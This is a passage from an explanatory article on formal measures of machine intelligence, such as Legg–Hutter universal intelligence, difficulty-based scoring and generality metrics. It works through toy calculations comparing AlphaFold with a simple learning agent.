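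*Tests of Machine Intelligence* proposes a less demanding way to include world knowledge. It replaces K(μ) with K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program for an environment μ when the program can consult a body of background knowledge D (the paper's example is Wikipedia). Information the program can look up in D doesn't add to its length, so tasks that draw on D gain weight. Other tasks keep roughly the same K, because their programs can ignore D.

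How much would D have to contain before the protein task mattered? Suppose that AlphaFold earns 0.9 more than the learner in the 2,000-bit protein environment, and the learner earns 0.1 more than AlphaFold in a 30-bit game. AlphaFold's lead in its environment is nine times as large, which makes up for only about three bits. It comes out ahead across the two environments if

0.9 × 2^(-L) > 0.1 × 2^(-30)

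where L is the new length of the protein program. The largest whole number that satisfies this is 33, so the background knowledge must save at least 1,967 bits.

Knowledge of physics alone cannot save that much. With the right laws and a good simulator in D, the program could calculate the protein's shape instead of storing it. But it would still need to specify the sequence, which takes about 258 bits for 60 amino acids. That alone is 225 bits too many. Choosing the amino acids at random would remove the need to specify them, but few random chains have a stable shape to predict.

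Biological data would shorten the program more. If D included the Protein Data Bank, the program could pick one of its structures at random and use the stored sequence and shape. The instructions that send the query, decode the answer and grade it would still take about 1,400 bits. An encyclopedia would not shorten these much, because the program needs working code and an encyclopedia only explains in words what a protein is. To shorten them substantially, D would also have to contain software for comparing protein structures, in a form the program could use with AlphaFold's encoding.

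The table shows how the weight of the protein task would change as D grew. The last two lengths are invented.

| What D supplies | Length of the protein program | Weight relative to a 30-bit game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 bits | 10^(-593) |
| The Protein Data Bank | 1,400 bits | 10^(-412) |
| The archive and general software for grading structures | 100 bits | 10^(-21) |
| The complete task as a ready-made routine | 20 bits | about 1,000 |

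The protein task outweighs the game only when D contains something close to that task. A program of 33 bits is about four characters long, which is enough to call a routine by a short name but not to describe what the routine should do. A library that included such a routine would probably include many others, such as ones for sorting lists, translating sentences and playing chess. Those tasks would gain similar weights, and AlphaFold would fail at them.

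The choice of D can also reward a system for its mistakes. If D contained AlphaFold 2's published parameters, the program for the environment that rewards agreement with AlphaFold 2's output might shrink from 3 billion bits to a few dozen. AlphaFold 2 would then earn a noticeable score for reproducing its own predictions, including the wrong ones.

### Restricting the tasks to those of human interest

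Shane Legg now regards the choice of reference machine as an unresolved part of the theory. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the original aim as a completely universal and mathematically clean definition. The reference machine is a free parameter in that definition, and changing it changes the weights of all the tasks. Legg suggested human intelligence in a human-like environment as a natural reference point, and said one could choose a machine that emphasises the kinds of environment people live in.

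This would not necessarily help AlphaFold. In the same interview, Legg described a test for human-level general intelligence. A system would have to match people on a broad range of the cognitive tasks that they can typically do, and testers would then search for tasks where people succeed and the system fails. They would find such tasks for AlphaFold immediately. Its ability to predict protein shapes would not count in its favour either, because people cannot typically do this.

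For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, Genewein and colleagues suggest keeping only tasks of "current and future human interest". This would keep tasks involving protein structures and the weather, and leave out most of the meaningless games that short random programs produce. The restriction could be hard, removing all other tasks, or soft, only giving them less weight. A soft restriction amounts to choosing a different reference machine.

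A hard restriction on the environments would invalidate many of the theory's optimality guarantees, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. If most computable environments were excluded, an agent designed for the remaining ones could outperform AIXI. Hibbard gives the example of a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, which nobody would want to ride in because AIXI would have to learn about roads from scratch.

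The measure would also lose its independence from human judgement, which Legg and Veness count among its strengths. Computability has a precise definition, but nobody can list the tasks that people will care about in the future, and the present ones have no agreed boundary. Genewein and colleagues note that any restriction adds strong assumptions, even if nobody states them. They use the Legg–Hutter score as a guide to what happens as the range of tasks grows, and do not propose to calculate it for real systems.

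If some tasks were removed but the rest kept their simplicity weights, the simplest remaining tasks would still dominate the score, and AlphaFold's skill would still add little to it. For example, if a program for noughts and crosses took 300 bits, that task would have about 10^512 times the weight of the 2,000-bit protein task. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 again would not change this ratio.

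The ranking becomes less predictable if the tasks on the list have equal weight. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and AlphaFold beats the table learner by 0.9 on one of them, which adds 0.0009 to its average. The learner would probably gain nothing on tasks such as translation or surgery, but it could earn some reward in simple games. If the list included ten such games and the learner led by 0.1 in each, it would gain 0.001 and finish just ahead. Splitting protein prediction into ten tasks, one for each kind of molecule that a protein can bind, would then put AlphaFold far ahead if it led by 0.9 in all of them.

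## Should simple tasks count for most?

The Legg–Hutter measure covers infinitely many environments, so it cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler environments more weight because they think a measure of intelligence should reward agents for using Occam's razor.

### The argument from Occam's razor

After a few rounds in an unknown environment, many hypotheses fit everything an agent has observed, so it cannot choose between them from its observations alone. Legg and Hutter compare this to an intelligence test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious answer is 10, but the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People who answer 10 prefer the simpler rule, and examiners mark their answer correct.

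The simpler hypothesis can still be wrong. In the game with twenty $10 notes, for example, a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no in the fatal 13th round and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore ask only that a measure reward the use of Occam's razor on average.

Some invented figures show how the simplicity weighting does this. Suppose the game also has a harmless version, and each note is worth 1/20 of a point. If the exception for round 13 adds 10 bits to the deadly version's program, that version has 1/1,024 of the harmless one's weight. A player who always says yes earns 1 in the harmless version and 0.6 in the deadly one. A player who says no only in round 13 earns 0.95 in both. Saying yes in that round gains 0.05 in the harmless version and loses 0.35 in the deadly one. With the simplicity weighting, the gain outweighs the loss by a factor of about 146. With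 equal weights, the player who says no in round 13 would score higher, although nothing in the first 12 rounds gives a reason to say no.

Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. Their example of an intricate environment that rewards every agent is therefore complex but easy. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the whole environment works, including the parts that don't affect reward.

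No simple rule that covers all environments could penalize complex ones much less than the Legg–Hutter measure does. Suppose a program of r bits calculates a different set of weights, which also add up to at most 1. An environment with a weight of 2^(-n) can then have a code word of about n bits, which the r-bit program helps to decode, so the environment's K is at most about r + n. The new weight can therefore exceed 2^(-K) by a factor of at most about 2^r. To give the 2,000-bit protein task a weight of one in a million, or about 2^(-20), the program would need about 1,980 bits, which in effect means writing the protein task into the rule.

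### Too much weight on trivial environments

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that a few trivial environments would dominate the score. They estimate that about 16 environments, with complexities of 4 bits or less, would have about 95 percent of the weight. (The figure is rough, since 16 weights of at least 1/16 each would already add up to at least 1.) An agent that was brilliant at complex tasks but bad at simple ones would therefore score badly. They also doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well on problems of every complexity.

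Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, makes a similar objection with a higher complexity limit of 100 bits. Almost all environments are above that limit, but an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below it.

The limit depends on how the reference machine encodes programs. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, points out that the combined weight of all programs of a given length can fall very slowly as the length grows. Suppose programs consist of 8-bit characters and finish with an END character. Programs of one character then have 1/256 of the total weight, and each additional character lowers the combined weight by only 1/256 of its value. Half of the total belongs to programs longer than about 177 characters, or 1,400 bits. Many of these long programs do what a much shorter one could, so the environments they produce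 may still be simple. Either way, this encoding doesn't help AlphaFold, because any particular 2,000-bit program still has a weight of 2^(-2,000).

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention two ways to reduce the influence of trivial environments. One, suggested by Hibbard, is to leave out every environment below some minimum complexity. This also reduces the dependence on the reference machine, but nobody knows where to set the minimum, and the test would no longer work for agents of low intelligence. The other is to use weights devised by the computer scientist Chris Wallace, which shrink very slowly as complexity increases and still add up to 1.

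Neither change would help AlphaFold much. With a minimum of 2,000 bits, the protein task would be among the simplest remaining, along with an enormous number of others. If there were 2^1,900 of them, its share of their combined weight would be about 10^(-572). Making the weights shrink more slowly with program length would shift weight from short programs to long ones in general, and hardly any long programs have anything to do with proteins.

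A shift towards complex environments would not necessarily hurt the weak learner either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain that complex environments often contain simple ones. An environment might play one easy game if the agent's first action is "up" and another if it is "down". Its program is longer than the program for either game, but the agent only plays one of them. In a more extreme case, the environment looks simple unless the agent performs one exact sequence of actions. If the sequence consists of 20 choices between two actions, a random agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of performing it. A learner that copes with easy games can therefore earn reward in many complex environments too.

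### Is the world simple?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. They consider "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret in very different ways. They also know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true than complex ones. Science finds both simple and complex things in nature. Elementary particles make up galaxies, and molecules make up cells, plants and mammals. Machine-learning theorists have an argument for simple models, but it concerns how well a model's predictions carry over to new data and does not assume that the truth is simple.

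Kolmogorov complexity is exactly defined once someone has chosen a reference machine, which partly answers the complaint about vagueness. The complaint about likelihood is harder to answer. Probabilities over infinitely many environments must eventually shrink towards zero along any list, including one ordered by complexity, but this only constrains the far end of the list. It gives no reason to think that a particular 30-bit environment is more likely than a particular 40-bit one, let alone a thousand times more likely.

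The weights could also express importance instead of likelihood. Alexander imagines a world chess champion on the sinking Titanic, who will almost certainly never play again, and still treats the champion's skill as relevant to intelligence. On that view, a measure can include environments that no agent will ever face, so Dominitz and Manski's objection is much weaker. But the appeal to Occam's razor is also much weaker, because the razor is a guide to what is probably true.

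Dominitz and Manski prefer decision methods that do not need probabilities. One of these, maximin, ranks choices by their worst possible result. Applied to agents in all computable environments, it produces a tie, because every agent gets zero reward in the environment that never gives any. Another, minimax regret, picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between the reward a choice gets and the most that any choice could have gotten. This also produces a tie, because for any agent, someone can design an environment that works like a combination lock, giving full reward only for a sequence of actions that the agent is very unlikely to try. Every agent's largest regret is therefore 1, or as close to 1 as one likes.

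AlphaFold, the table learner and AIXI therefore tie under both methods unless someone first narrows the set of environments. Dominitz and Manski would accept this, because they consider the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities the core of intelligence.

### Is breadth worth rewarding?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) values specialised excellence above generality. Its model example is AlphaFold, and it argues that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry would probably do worse at each than a specialist. The paper treats people as specialists too. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers play far better.

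They classify Legg and Hutter's definition as "Not Feasible". An agent that spread finite resources over infinitely many tasks would have almost nothing for each one. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no single algorithm works best on every problem.

Legg and Hutter had already answered a critic who used the same theorem. The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely, but the simplicity weighting makes simpler ones more likely. The weighting also weakens the argument about resources, since an agent can earn most of the score from a limited number of simple environments and neglect the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that a society with limited resources should spend them on useful tasks, which is a reason to build AlphaFold but doesn't determine how intelligent it is.

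They propose rating systems by how quickly they learn new, useful tasks, and leave others to define "useful." AlphaFold would not score highly on this measure either, because it does not learn new tasks once its weights are frozen.

### Scoring by difficulty

Hernández-Orallo's alternative grew out of the C-test, a set of letter sequences that he developed in the 1990s. One item asks what follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The test groups items by difficulty, measured by the complexity of the sequence, and adds up the share of correct answers at each level. For a sequence, the shortest program is both the description of the task and its solution. In an interactive environment the two can differ, as in Legg and Hutter's intricate environment that pays everyone. Hernández-Orallo therefore measures difficulty by the solution:

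difficulty of μ = length of the shortest policy π with V(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a tolerance, such as 0.1, and any policy that reaches the threshold is acceptable. The score is

Σ(h) [share of the tasks of difficulty h for which the agent is acceptable]

where every level h counts equally. An agent that succeeds at everything up to level 20 scores twice as much as one that stops at level 10. Hernández-Orallo thinks this fits our intuition better, because few examiners would give easy questions more marks than hard ones.

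The sum stays finite without weights because an agent can't solve a task whose difficulty exceeds the agent's own length. If it did, the agent itself would be a shorter solution, and the task's difficulty would be lower. A 500-bit table learner can therefore score at most about 500. AlphaFold 2 is billions of bits long, so its maximum score is far higher.

Suppose there are 100 levels, each worth one point. The learner solves every task up to level 10 and none beyond, so it scores 10. The specialist solves nothing up to level 20 and a share s of the tasks on each of the remaining 80 levels, so it scores 80s. The specialist scores higher if s is greater than 0.125. If the weights instead started at 1/2 and halved with each level, the learner would score about 0.999, and the specialist would score less than one in a million even if s were 1.

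The threshold can also hurt a weak learner, since it gives no credit for partial success. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent has to earn at least 0.9. In the two-action game that rewards one particular action, the table learner earns about 0.95 and passes if the reward is spread evenly over many rounds. If the reward halves each round, it earns 0.65 and gets no credit. A specialist whose constant default happened to be the right action would pass both versions.

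AlphaFold would still have trouble reaching a share of 0.125. In one environment, the task is to give the shape of a single protein of 60 amino acids. A policy can solve it by outputting a stored answer, with no knowledge of any other protein. The shape takes about 300 bits to store, and if the instructions for sending it take another 300, the difficulty is 600 bits. The task would be too difficult for the practical test that Hernández-Orallo suggests, which could stop at a difficulty of 200 because searching for policies of that length without prior knowledge is already very hard.

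Even without that limit, the protein environment would be a tiny part of its own level. Infinitely many environments can have the same difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo cannot count them equally. Within each level, he goes back to the simplicity weighting and gives each environment a share proportional to 2^(-K). A combination lock with a difficulty of 600 bits might need a program of only 700 bits, since the program just stores the sequence and checks it. The protein environment needs 2,000 bits, so its weight is about 10^(-391) times that of one such lock.

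Environments that test an agent on the shapes of thousands of natural proteins are harder, because a policy that stored all the answers would be very long. But a policy could instead calculate the shapes from physical law, which by the earlier guess takes about 32,000 bits. That limits the difficulty to about 32,000 bits unless the definition includes running time, as one of Hernández-Orallo's variants does. At those levels of difficulty too, protein tasks would share the weight with a vast number of locks and other puzzles that have shorter programs.

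### An election among environments

Alexander drops numerical scores and compares two agents by an election in which the environments are the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if both earn the same. But with infinitely many voters, it isn't obvious what counts as a majority. If the environments form an endless numbered list, for example, there are as many even-numbered ones as odd-numbered ones.

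An ultrafilter settles such cases by specifying which sets of voters win. It has to meet four conditions:

1. The empty set does not win.
2. If a set wins, every larger set that contains it also wins.
3. If two sets win, the set of voters they have in common also wins.
4. For any set, either that set wins or the set of all other voters does.

Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments in which A earns more form a winning set. The conditions guarantee that exactly one of three results holds (A ranks higher, B ranks higher or they tie), and that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Alexander took the idea from a 1972 theorem by the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann. The theorem shows that ultrafilters correspond to the voting rules that respect unanimous preferences and rank any two candidates only by how voters rank those two.

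Some ultrafilters are dictatorships, in which one environment decides every election. In the others, called free ultrafilters, no finite set of environments can win, so the votes of the simplest million environments cannot change the result. The size of a victory doesn't matter either, because an agent gets one vote from an environment whether it earns 10,000 more than its rival there or 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that it multiplies all rewards by 10,000.

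Removing the advantage of simple environments does not by itself help AlphaFold. Alexander's method covers only agents and environments without randomness, so suppose AlphaFold 2 has a fixed random seed and a constant default action. In every environment that never sends a protein query, it acts the same as an agent that always takes the default action. If those environments form a winning set, the two agents tie despite AlphaFold's knowledge of proteins. Under the Legg–Hutter measure, that knowledge would add something like 10^(-602) to its score.

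The result depends on the list of voters and the choice of ultrafilter. Suppose the even-numbered environments are protein tasks that AlphaFold wins, and the odd-numbered ones are simple games that the learner wins. The fourth condition requires one of these groups to win, but the definition doesn't determine which. Nobody can find out by checking a specific free ultrafilter, because mathematicians have proved that they exist and that no one can exhibit one.

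Alexander also allows elections restricted to one specialty. For chess, the voters could be a list of chess programs, each listed twice so that the agent plays it once as white and once as black. The agent gains a point for a win and loses one for a loss. With a similar list of protein tasks, AlphaFold would rank above the table learner whichever free ultrafilter was chosen, as long as it beat the table learner on all but finitely many tasks.

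### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed a measure in 2008 that applies to one situation at a time. It ranks all possible outcomes by how desirable they are for the agent, then asks what share of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved:

optimisation power = −log2(share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best thousandth scores about 10 bits. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, developed a related measure that compares policies. It is based on the probability that a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well as the agent's.

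The result depends heavily on how one draws the rival policies. Suppose they choose every action at random. By the estimate of 5 bits per amino acid, even a random but plausible chain of 60 amino acids would match the true shape about once in 2^300 attempts, so AlphaFold's answer scores at least 300 bits. But the table learner would score about 718 bits in a trivial game of 1,000 rounds that rewards one of two actions. It gets about 950 rounds right, which coin tosses would do with a probability of about 2^(-718). The score is so high because every extra round makes the same simple habit harder to match by luck.

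If the rivals are random programs instead, short policies are common among them. A program that always takes the rewarded action might need only 10 bits, so at least one rival in 1,024 would match the learner, which would score at most 10 bits. The shortest program that outputs the protein's shape takes about 600 bits, so AlphaFold's answer could score up to 600. When rivals are drawn this way, the score can never exceed the length of the shortest policy that does as well, so it is closely related to Hernández-Orallo's measure of difficulty.

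Optimisation power also measures the difference between a good prediction and a superhuman one. Suppose reducing the error from 2.8 to 0.96 ångströms rules out half the remaining possibilities for each amino acid. For a protein of 60 amino acids, the improvement would add 60 bits. The same improvement would barely change the Legg–Hutter score.

But a single environment is a poor test of intelligence. Alexander proves that for any agent in any environment without randomness, a second agent can earn the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. A recording of AlphaFold's answer would therefore earn the same 600 bits. A short recording would fail if the environment picked a protein at random from thousands, but that environment would still test only knowledge of proteins.

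Yudkowsky described intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, not as optimisation power alone. Combining results from different domains requires a weight for each domain. If the weights were again 2^(-K), AlphaFold's 600 bits in the small-protein environment would contribute about 6 × 10^(-600) to the total.

### The specialist's share of the tasks

AlphaFold's score depends on both the penalty for complexity and the share of tasks that belong to its domain. The table varies these separately, using the 100 levels from the toy case, and rescales all scores so that the maximum is about 1. The learner again solves every task up to level 10, and the specialist solves every task in its domain, which lies entirely above level 20.

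| Weight of the levels | Learner | Specialist whose domain is a millionth of the harder tasks | Specialist whose domain is a quarter of the harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves with each level | 0.999 | 10^(-12) | 2 × 10^(-7) |
| Equal | 0.1 | 8 × 10^(-7) | 0.2 |

Removing the penalty raises the specialist's score by a factor of about 840,000 in either column, but the specialist overtakes the learner only if its domain is also a large part of the test. Hernández-Orallo's method removes the penalty between levels but leaves protein tasks with a minute share of each level, so it helps AlphaFold very little. An election among all environments has the same problem unless the ultrafilter favours protein tasks. AlphaFold does well in an election restricted to proteins, or when optimisation power is measured in a protein environment, because in both cases its domain is the whole test. A table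 learner would win just as easily if the test consisted only of games that reward a repeated action.

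## Does a low score show that a system is narrow?

A low score does not show that a system is narrow, because a system that is bad at everything also scores low. Legg and Hutter attribute Deep Blue's low universal intelligence to its narrowness, but they already knew that it could only play chess.

Legg and Hutter place a random agent, which has no specialty, at the bottom of the scale. In the version of the measure with mirror-image environments, the random agent, an agent that repeats one action forever, and AlphaFold in its simple wrapper all score exactly 0, so a reader can't tell from the scores which agent can predict the shape of a protein. Under the original formula the scores may differ, but AlphaFold's skill accounts for almost none of the difference.

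A high score does not prove breadth either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's agent, which solves only problems with less than 20 bits of complexity, could score close to the maximum and still be unable to play noughts and crosses.

### One total, many profiles

Very different agents can have the same total. Suppose there are only two environments, of 5 and 10 bits.

| Agent | Value at 5 bits (weight 0.03125) | Value at 10 bits (weight 0.00098) | Total |
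|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.01875 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.01875 |

Agent B has nearly mastered an environment in which agent A earns no reward. A lead of 0.03 in the simpler environment is enough for A to match B's overall score, because that environment has 32 times the weight.

An average doesn't show which tasks a system fails. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that two systems can have the same mean performance when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Genewein and colleagues write that the Legg–Hutter score rises smoothly with computing power, given ideal algorithms, but that a real system's abilities may be very uneven compared with a person's.

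The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that no single number can capture general intelligence. They define it as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Scoring this ability requires sorting tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts, and another way of doing so that is about as plausible will give the same system a very different score. Leike and Hutter make a similar point mathematically with their results on reference machines.

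Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrow compared with people by almost any plausible standard. Their two positions are compatible, because one can see that a chess program is narrower than a person by listing many kinds of task that only the person can do, without deciding how much chess is worth compared with conversation.

### Adding a learner to AlphaFold

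Suppose an engineer replaces the default behaviour in AlphaFold's wrapper with Legg and Hutter's table learner. The change takes a few lines of code and does not alter AlphaFold itself, so a biologist who submits a protein sequence gets the same structure as before.

However, the universal intelligence score rises to about that of the table learner. On Legg and Veness's AIQ test, AlphaFold has an expected score of 0. Using the simple learner Freq as the default would raise this to about Freq's own score, which was at least 25 points in Vadinský's experiments.

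If the engineer then deleted AlphaFold and kept the learner, the score would barely change, but the system would no longer be useful to biologists. The combined system's score therefore depends almost entirely on the learner, which none of the users need.

By this reference's definition of a specialist, the combined system is less narrow than AlphaFold alone, because it can also do something useful in a coin game. However, neither AlphaFold nor the learner can use what the other has learned.

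An older idea of narrowness deals with this case better. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes narrow AI as tied to specific tasks. If the context or task changes a little, people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works well again. AlphaFold with a learner attached is still narrow in this sense. If an environment sends protein sequences backwards, the wrapper recognises a query and runs AlphaFold instead of the learner, so the answer is wrong every time.

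People might not score very well on the measure. Legg and Hutter expect a person to spot and exploit the pattern in an extremely simple environment. They are unsure how well a person would do in more complex ones, because much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory signals. They suspect that some learning algorithms may have about as much universal intelligence as a person, or more. In the experiments that Legg and Veness mention, people did no better than Q-learning. If a low score showed that a system was narrow, a person who scored below Q-learning would count as narrower than a program that only keeps a table of expected rewards.

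Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people depend on a very specific environment too. A person's plans would fail almost at once in interstellar space, the deep sea or the middle of the sky, and people cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Human abilities seem general mainly because people usually judge generality by the tasks that humans do.

### Models that cover a whole field

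Some scientific models handle many tasks within one field. Aurora, a Microsoft model of the Earth system, has 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then trained it further for separate forecasting tasks. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) compared it with conventional forecasts.

| Task | Result |
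|---|---|
| Air pollution, 5 days ahead | Better than the conventional simulation on 74 percent of targets |
| Ocean waves, 10 days ahead | Better than the conventional model on 86 percent of targets |
| Tracks of tropical cyclones, 5 days ahead | Better than seven forecasting centres on all targets |
| High-resolution weather, 10 days ahead | Better than the conventional model on 92 percent of targets |

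Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a comparable model for biology. It learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on 9.3 trillion letters from every domain of life. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and can take in a million letters at once. In *Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) used it to predict which mutations are harmful and to write new sequences as long as a small genome. On variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 distinguished harmless from harmful mutations with over 90 percent accuracy.

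Most people would call these models broader than GenCast or AlphaFold, but this kind of breadth adds very little to Υ. If a model masters n tasks of equal weight, their combined weight is n times that of one task, which is equivalent to shortening one task's program by log2(n) bits. That is 2 bits for four tasks and about 10 for a thousand. Each amino acid in a protein task adds about 9.3 bits to the program, so covering a thousand such tasks would raise a model's score little more than shortening a specialist's one protein by a single amino acid.

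The tasks in a field rarely have equal weight, which makes breadth count for even less. A program that simulates air pollution must simulate the atmosphere and some chemistry. If the chemistry adds 5,000 bits to the program, the pollution task has about 10^(-1,505) times the weight of the weather task. A weather model that also learned to forecast pollution would add almost nothing to its score.

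An idealised ocean wave may need a much shorter program than an atmosphere. If the wave task needed 4,000 bits and the weather task 16,000, the wave task would have about 10^3,612 times the weight. A model that could forecast only those waves would then have practically the same domain weight as one that also forecast weather, pollution and cyclones, because the task with the shortest program would account for nearly all of the domain's weight, however many other tasks it contained.

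Evo 2 may still score quite differently from AlphaFold. A model trained to continue DNA sequences would probably also continue a simple repeating pattern such as ACACAC, since real genomes contain many repeats. If a wrapper translated observations into DNA letters and predictions into actions, Evo 2 could earn reward in short games of guessing the next symbol. Its score would depend far more on its ability to continue simple patterns than on anything it had learned about mutations.

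### Goertzel's measures of ability and breadth

One remedy is to report breadth separately from ability. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) proposed definitions for agents that are partly universal and partly specialised, as people and practical AI systems are. It includes two measures of ability and a "degree of generality" that was meant to separate general from narrow AI rigorously. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) gives formulas for both ability and generality.

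The measure of ability, called pragmatic general intelligence, extends Legg and Hutter's formula by giving goals their own symbol:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g within it. T is a period of time, and τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length and 0 otherwise. V is the agent's expected reward for pursuing the goal during that period. The weights need not depend on program length, so a tester can favor the environments and goals that a system is likely to meet. An "efficient" version divides each term by the computing resources the agent uses.

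Intellectual breadth measures how evenly an agent's success is distributed. Each combination of environment, goal and period is a context, c. Let w(c) be the context's weight, and let χ(c) be the agent's expected reward there per unit of computing resources. The share of the agent's total success that comes from context c is

p(c) = w(c) · χ(c) / Σ w · χ

and its breadth is the entropy of these shares:

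breadth = −Σ p(c) · log2 p(c)

An agent has a breadth of 0 bits if all its success comes from one context. If its success comes equally from 1,000 contexts, its breadth is log2(1,000), or about 9.97 bits.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a toy case with 1,000 equally weighted contexts, in which every agent uses the same resources. The random agent earns 0.1 in every context. The weak learner earns 0.2 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the rest.

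| Agent | Pragmatic general intelligence | Breadth in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist that earns 0.9 in one context and nothing elsewhere | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Specialist that earns 0.9 in one context and acts at random elsewhere | 0.1008 | 9.95 |
| Weak learner | 0.15 | 9.88 |
| Random agent | 0.1 | 9.97 |

Breadth distinguishes the specialist only if the specialist earns no reward outside its domain. If it acts randomly there instead, its breadth score is almost as high as that of the random agent, which scores highest because it is equally bad at everything. The weak learner scores slightly lower on breadth than the random agent because it is good at some things.

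Dividing by computing resources can make the problem worse. If a protein prediction uses a million times as much computing as a random action, the share from AlphaFold's success with proteins falls almost to zero, and the breadth of the specialist with the random default rises to 9.96 bits.

A simple correction, not part of Goertzel's definition, is to count only the reward an agent earns above the random agent's. Both specialists then have a breadth of 0, and the weak learner has a breadth of log2(500), about 8.97 bits. The random agent has no gains, so its breadth is undefined, which seems right for an agent with no skill.

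Even with this correction, a tester has to supply weights for the environments and goals, suitable time periods, and figures for the resources each agent uses. If the list contained only 1,000 proteins and AlphaFold did equally well on all of them, its breadth would be 9.97 bits. If the weights were 2^(-K), its skill with proteins would have almost no effect on its breadth unless it earned no reward elsewhere.

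### The generality metric

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) define breadth differently in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Since no agent with limited resources can do everything, they call an agent fully general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty. An agent that handles only easy tasks can therefore be fully general, as long as it handles all of them.

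Their calculation uses the difficulty-based scoring described earlier. Let ψ(h) be an agent's average performance on tasks of difficulty h. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next quantity, M, gives more weight to success on harder tasks:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

The agent's spread and generality are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and generality = 1/S

If an agent solves every task up to level 10 and none beyond, Ψ is 10 and M is 50, so the spread is 0 and the generality is infinite. The spread grows as more of an agent's success comes from harder tasks while it fails easier ones.

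To compare results on different scales, the paper also defines a normalised generality that runs from −1 to +1. A perfect step from success to failure gives +1, success that doesn't depend on difficulty gives 0, and success only on the hardest tasks gives −1. If difficulty runs from 0 to q, the size of the normalised value is in effect

√( |S² − Ψ(q − Ψ)| / (Ψ(q − Ψ)) )

with a plus sign if S² is less than Ψ(q − Ψ) and a minus sign if it is greater.

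The table uses a scale from 0 to 100. Its specialists are the ones from the earlier comparison of scoring methods, and their domains begin at level 20.

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learner that solves everything up to level 10 | 10 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Random agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time at every level | 10 | 30 | 0.03 | 0 |
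| Random agent whose success rate starts at 1 and halves with each level | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | +0.99 |
| Specialist that solves a quarter of the harder tasks | 20 | 45 | 0.02 | −0.5 |
| Specialist that solves a millionth of the harder tasks | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.45 |
| The specialist with a millionth, plus the weak learner | 10 | 0.09 | 11 | almost +1 |

Normalised generality separates both specialists from the weak learner, which Υ alone cannot do reliably. Plain generality is less reliable because an agent that succeeds at almost nothing has little success to spread out, and this raises its score. The specialist with the tiny domain therefore gets a generality of 10, far above that of the specialist with the larger domain.

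Generality has to be read together with capability. A random agent's generality depends on how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get harder. If it solves easy tasks much more often than hard ones, its generality is almost the maximum, and only its low capability distinguishes it from a competent agent. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which introduced an earlier version of the metric, makes the related point that an agent perfect up to difficulty 2 and one perfect up to difficulty 5 both have infinite generality.

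The last row shows that adding a separate learner affects this metric too, raising the specialist's score from −0.45 to almost +1. The new score accurately describes the system's performance on easy tasks, but it would be misleading as a measure of what the protein model can do.

The metric has identified real specialists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had attempted letter series, with difficulty measured by Kt. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that fitted the pattern and failed on easy ones that didn't.

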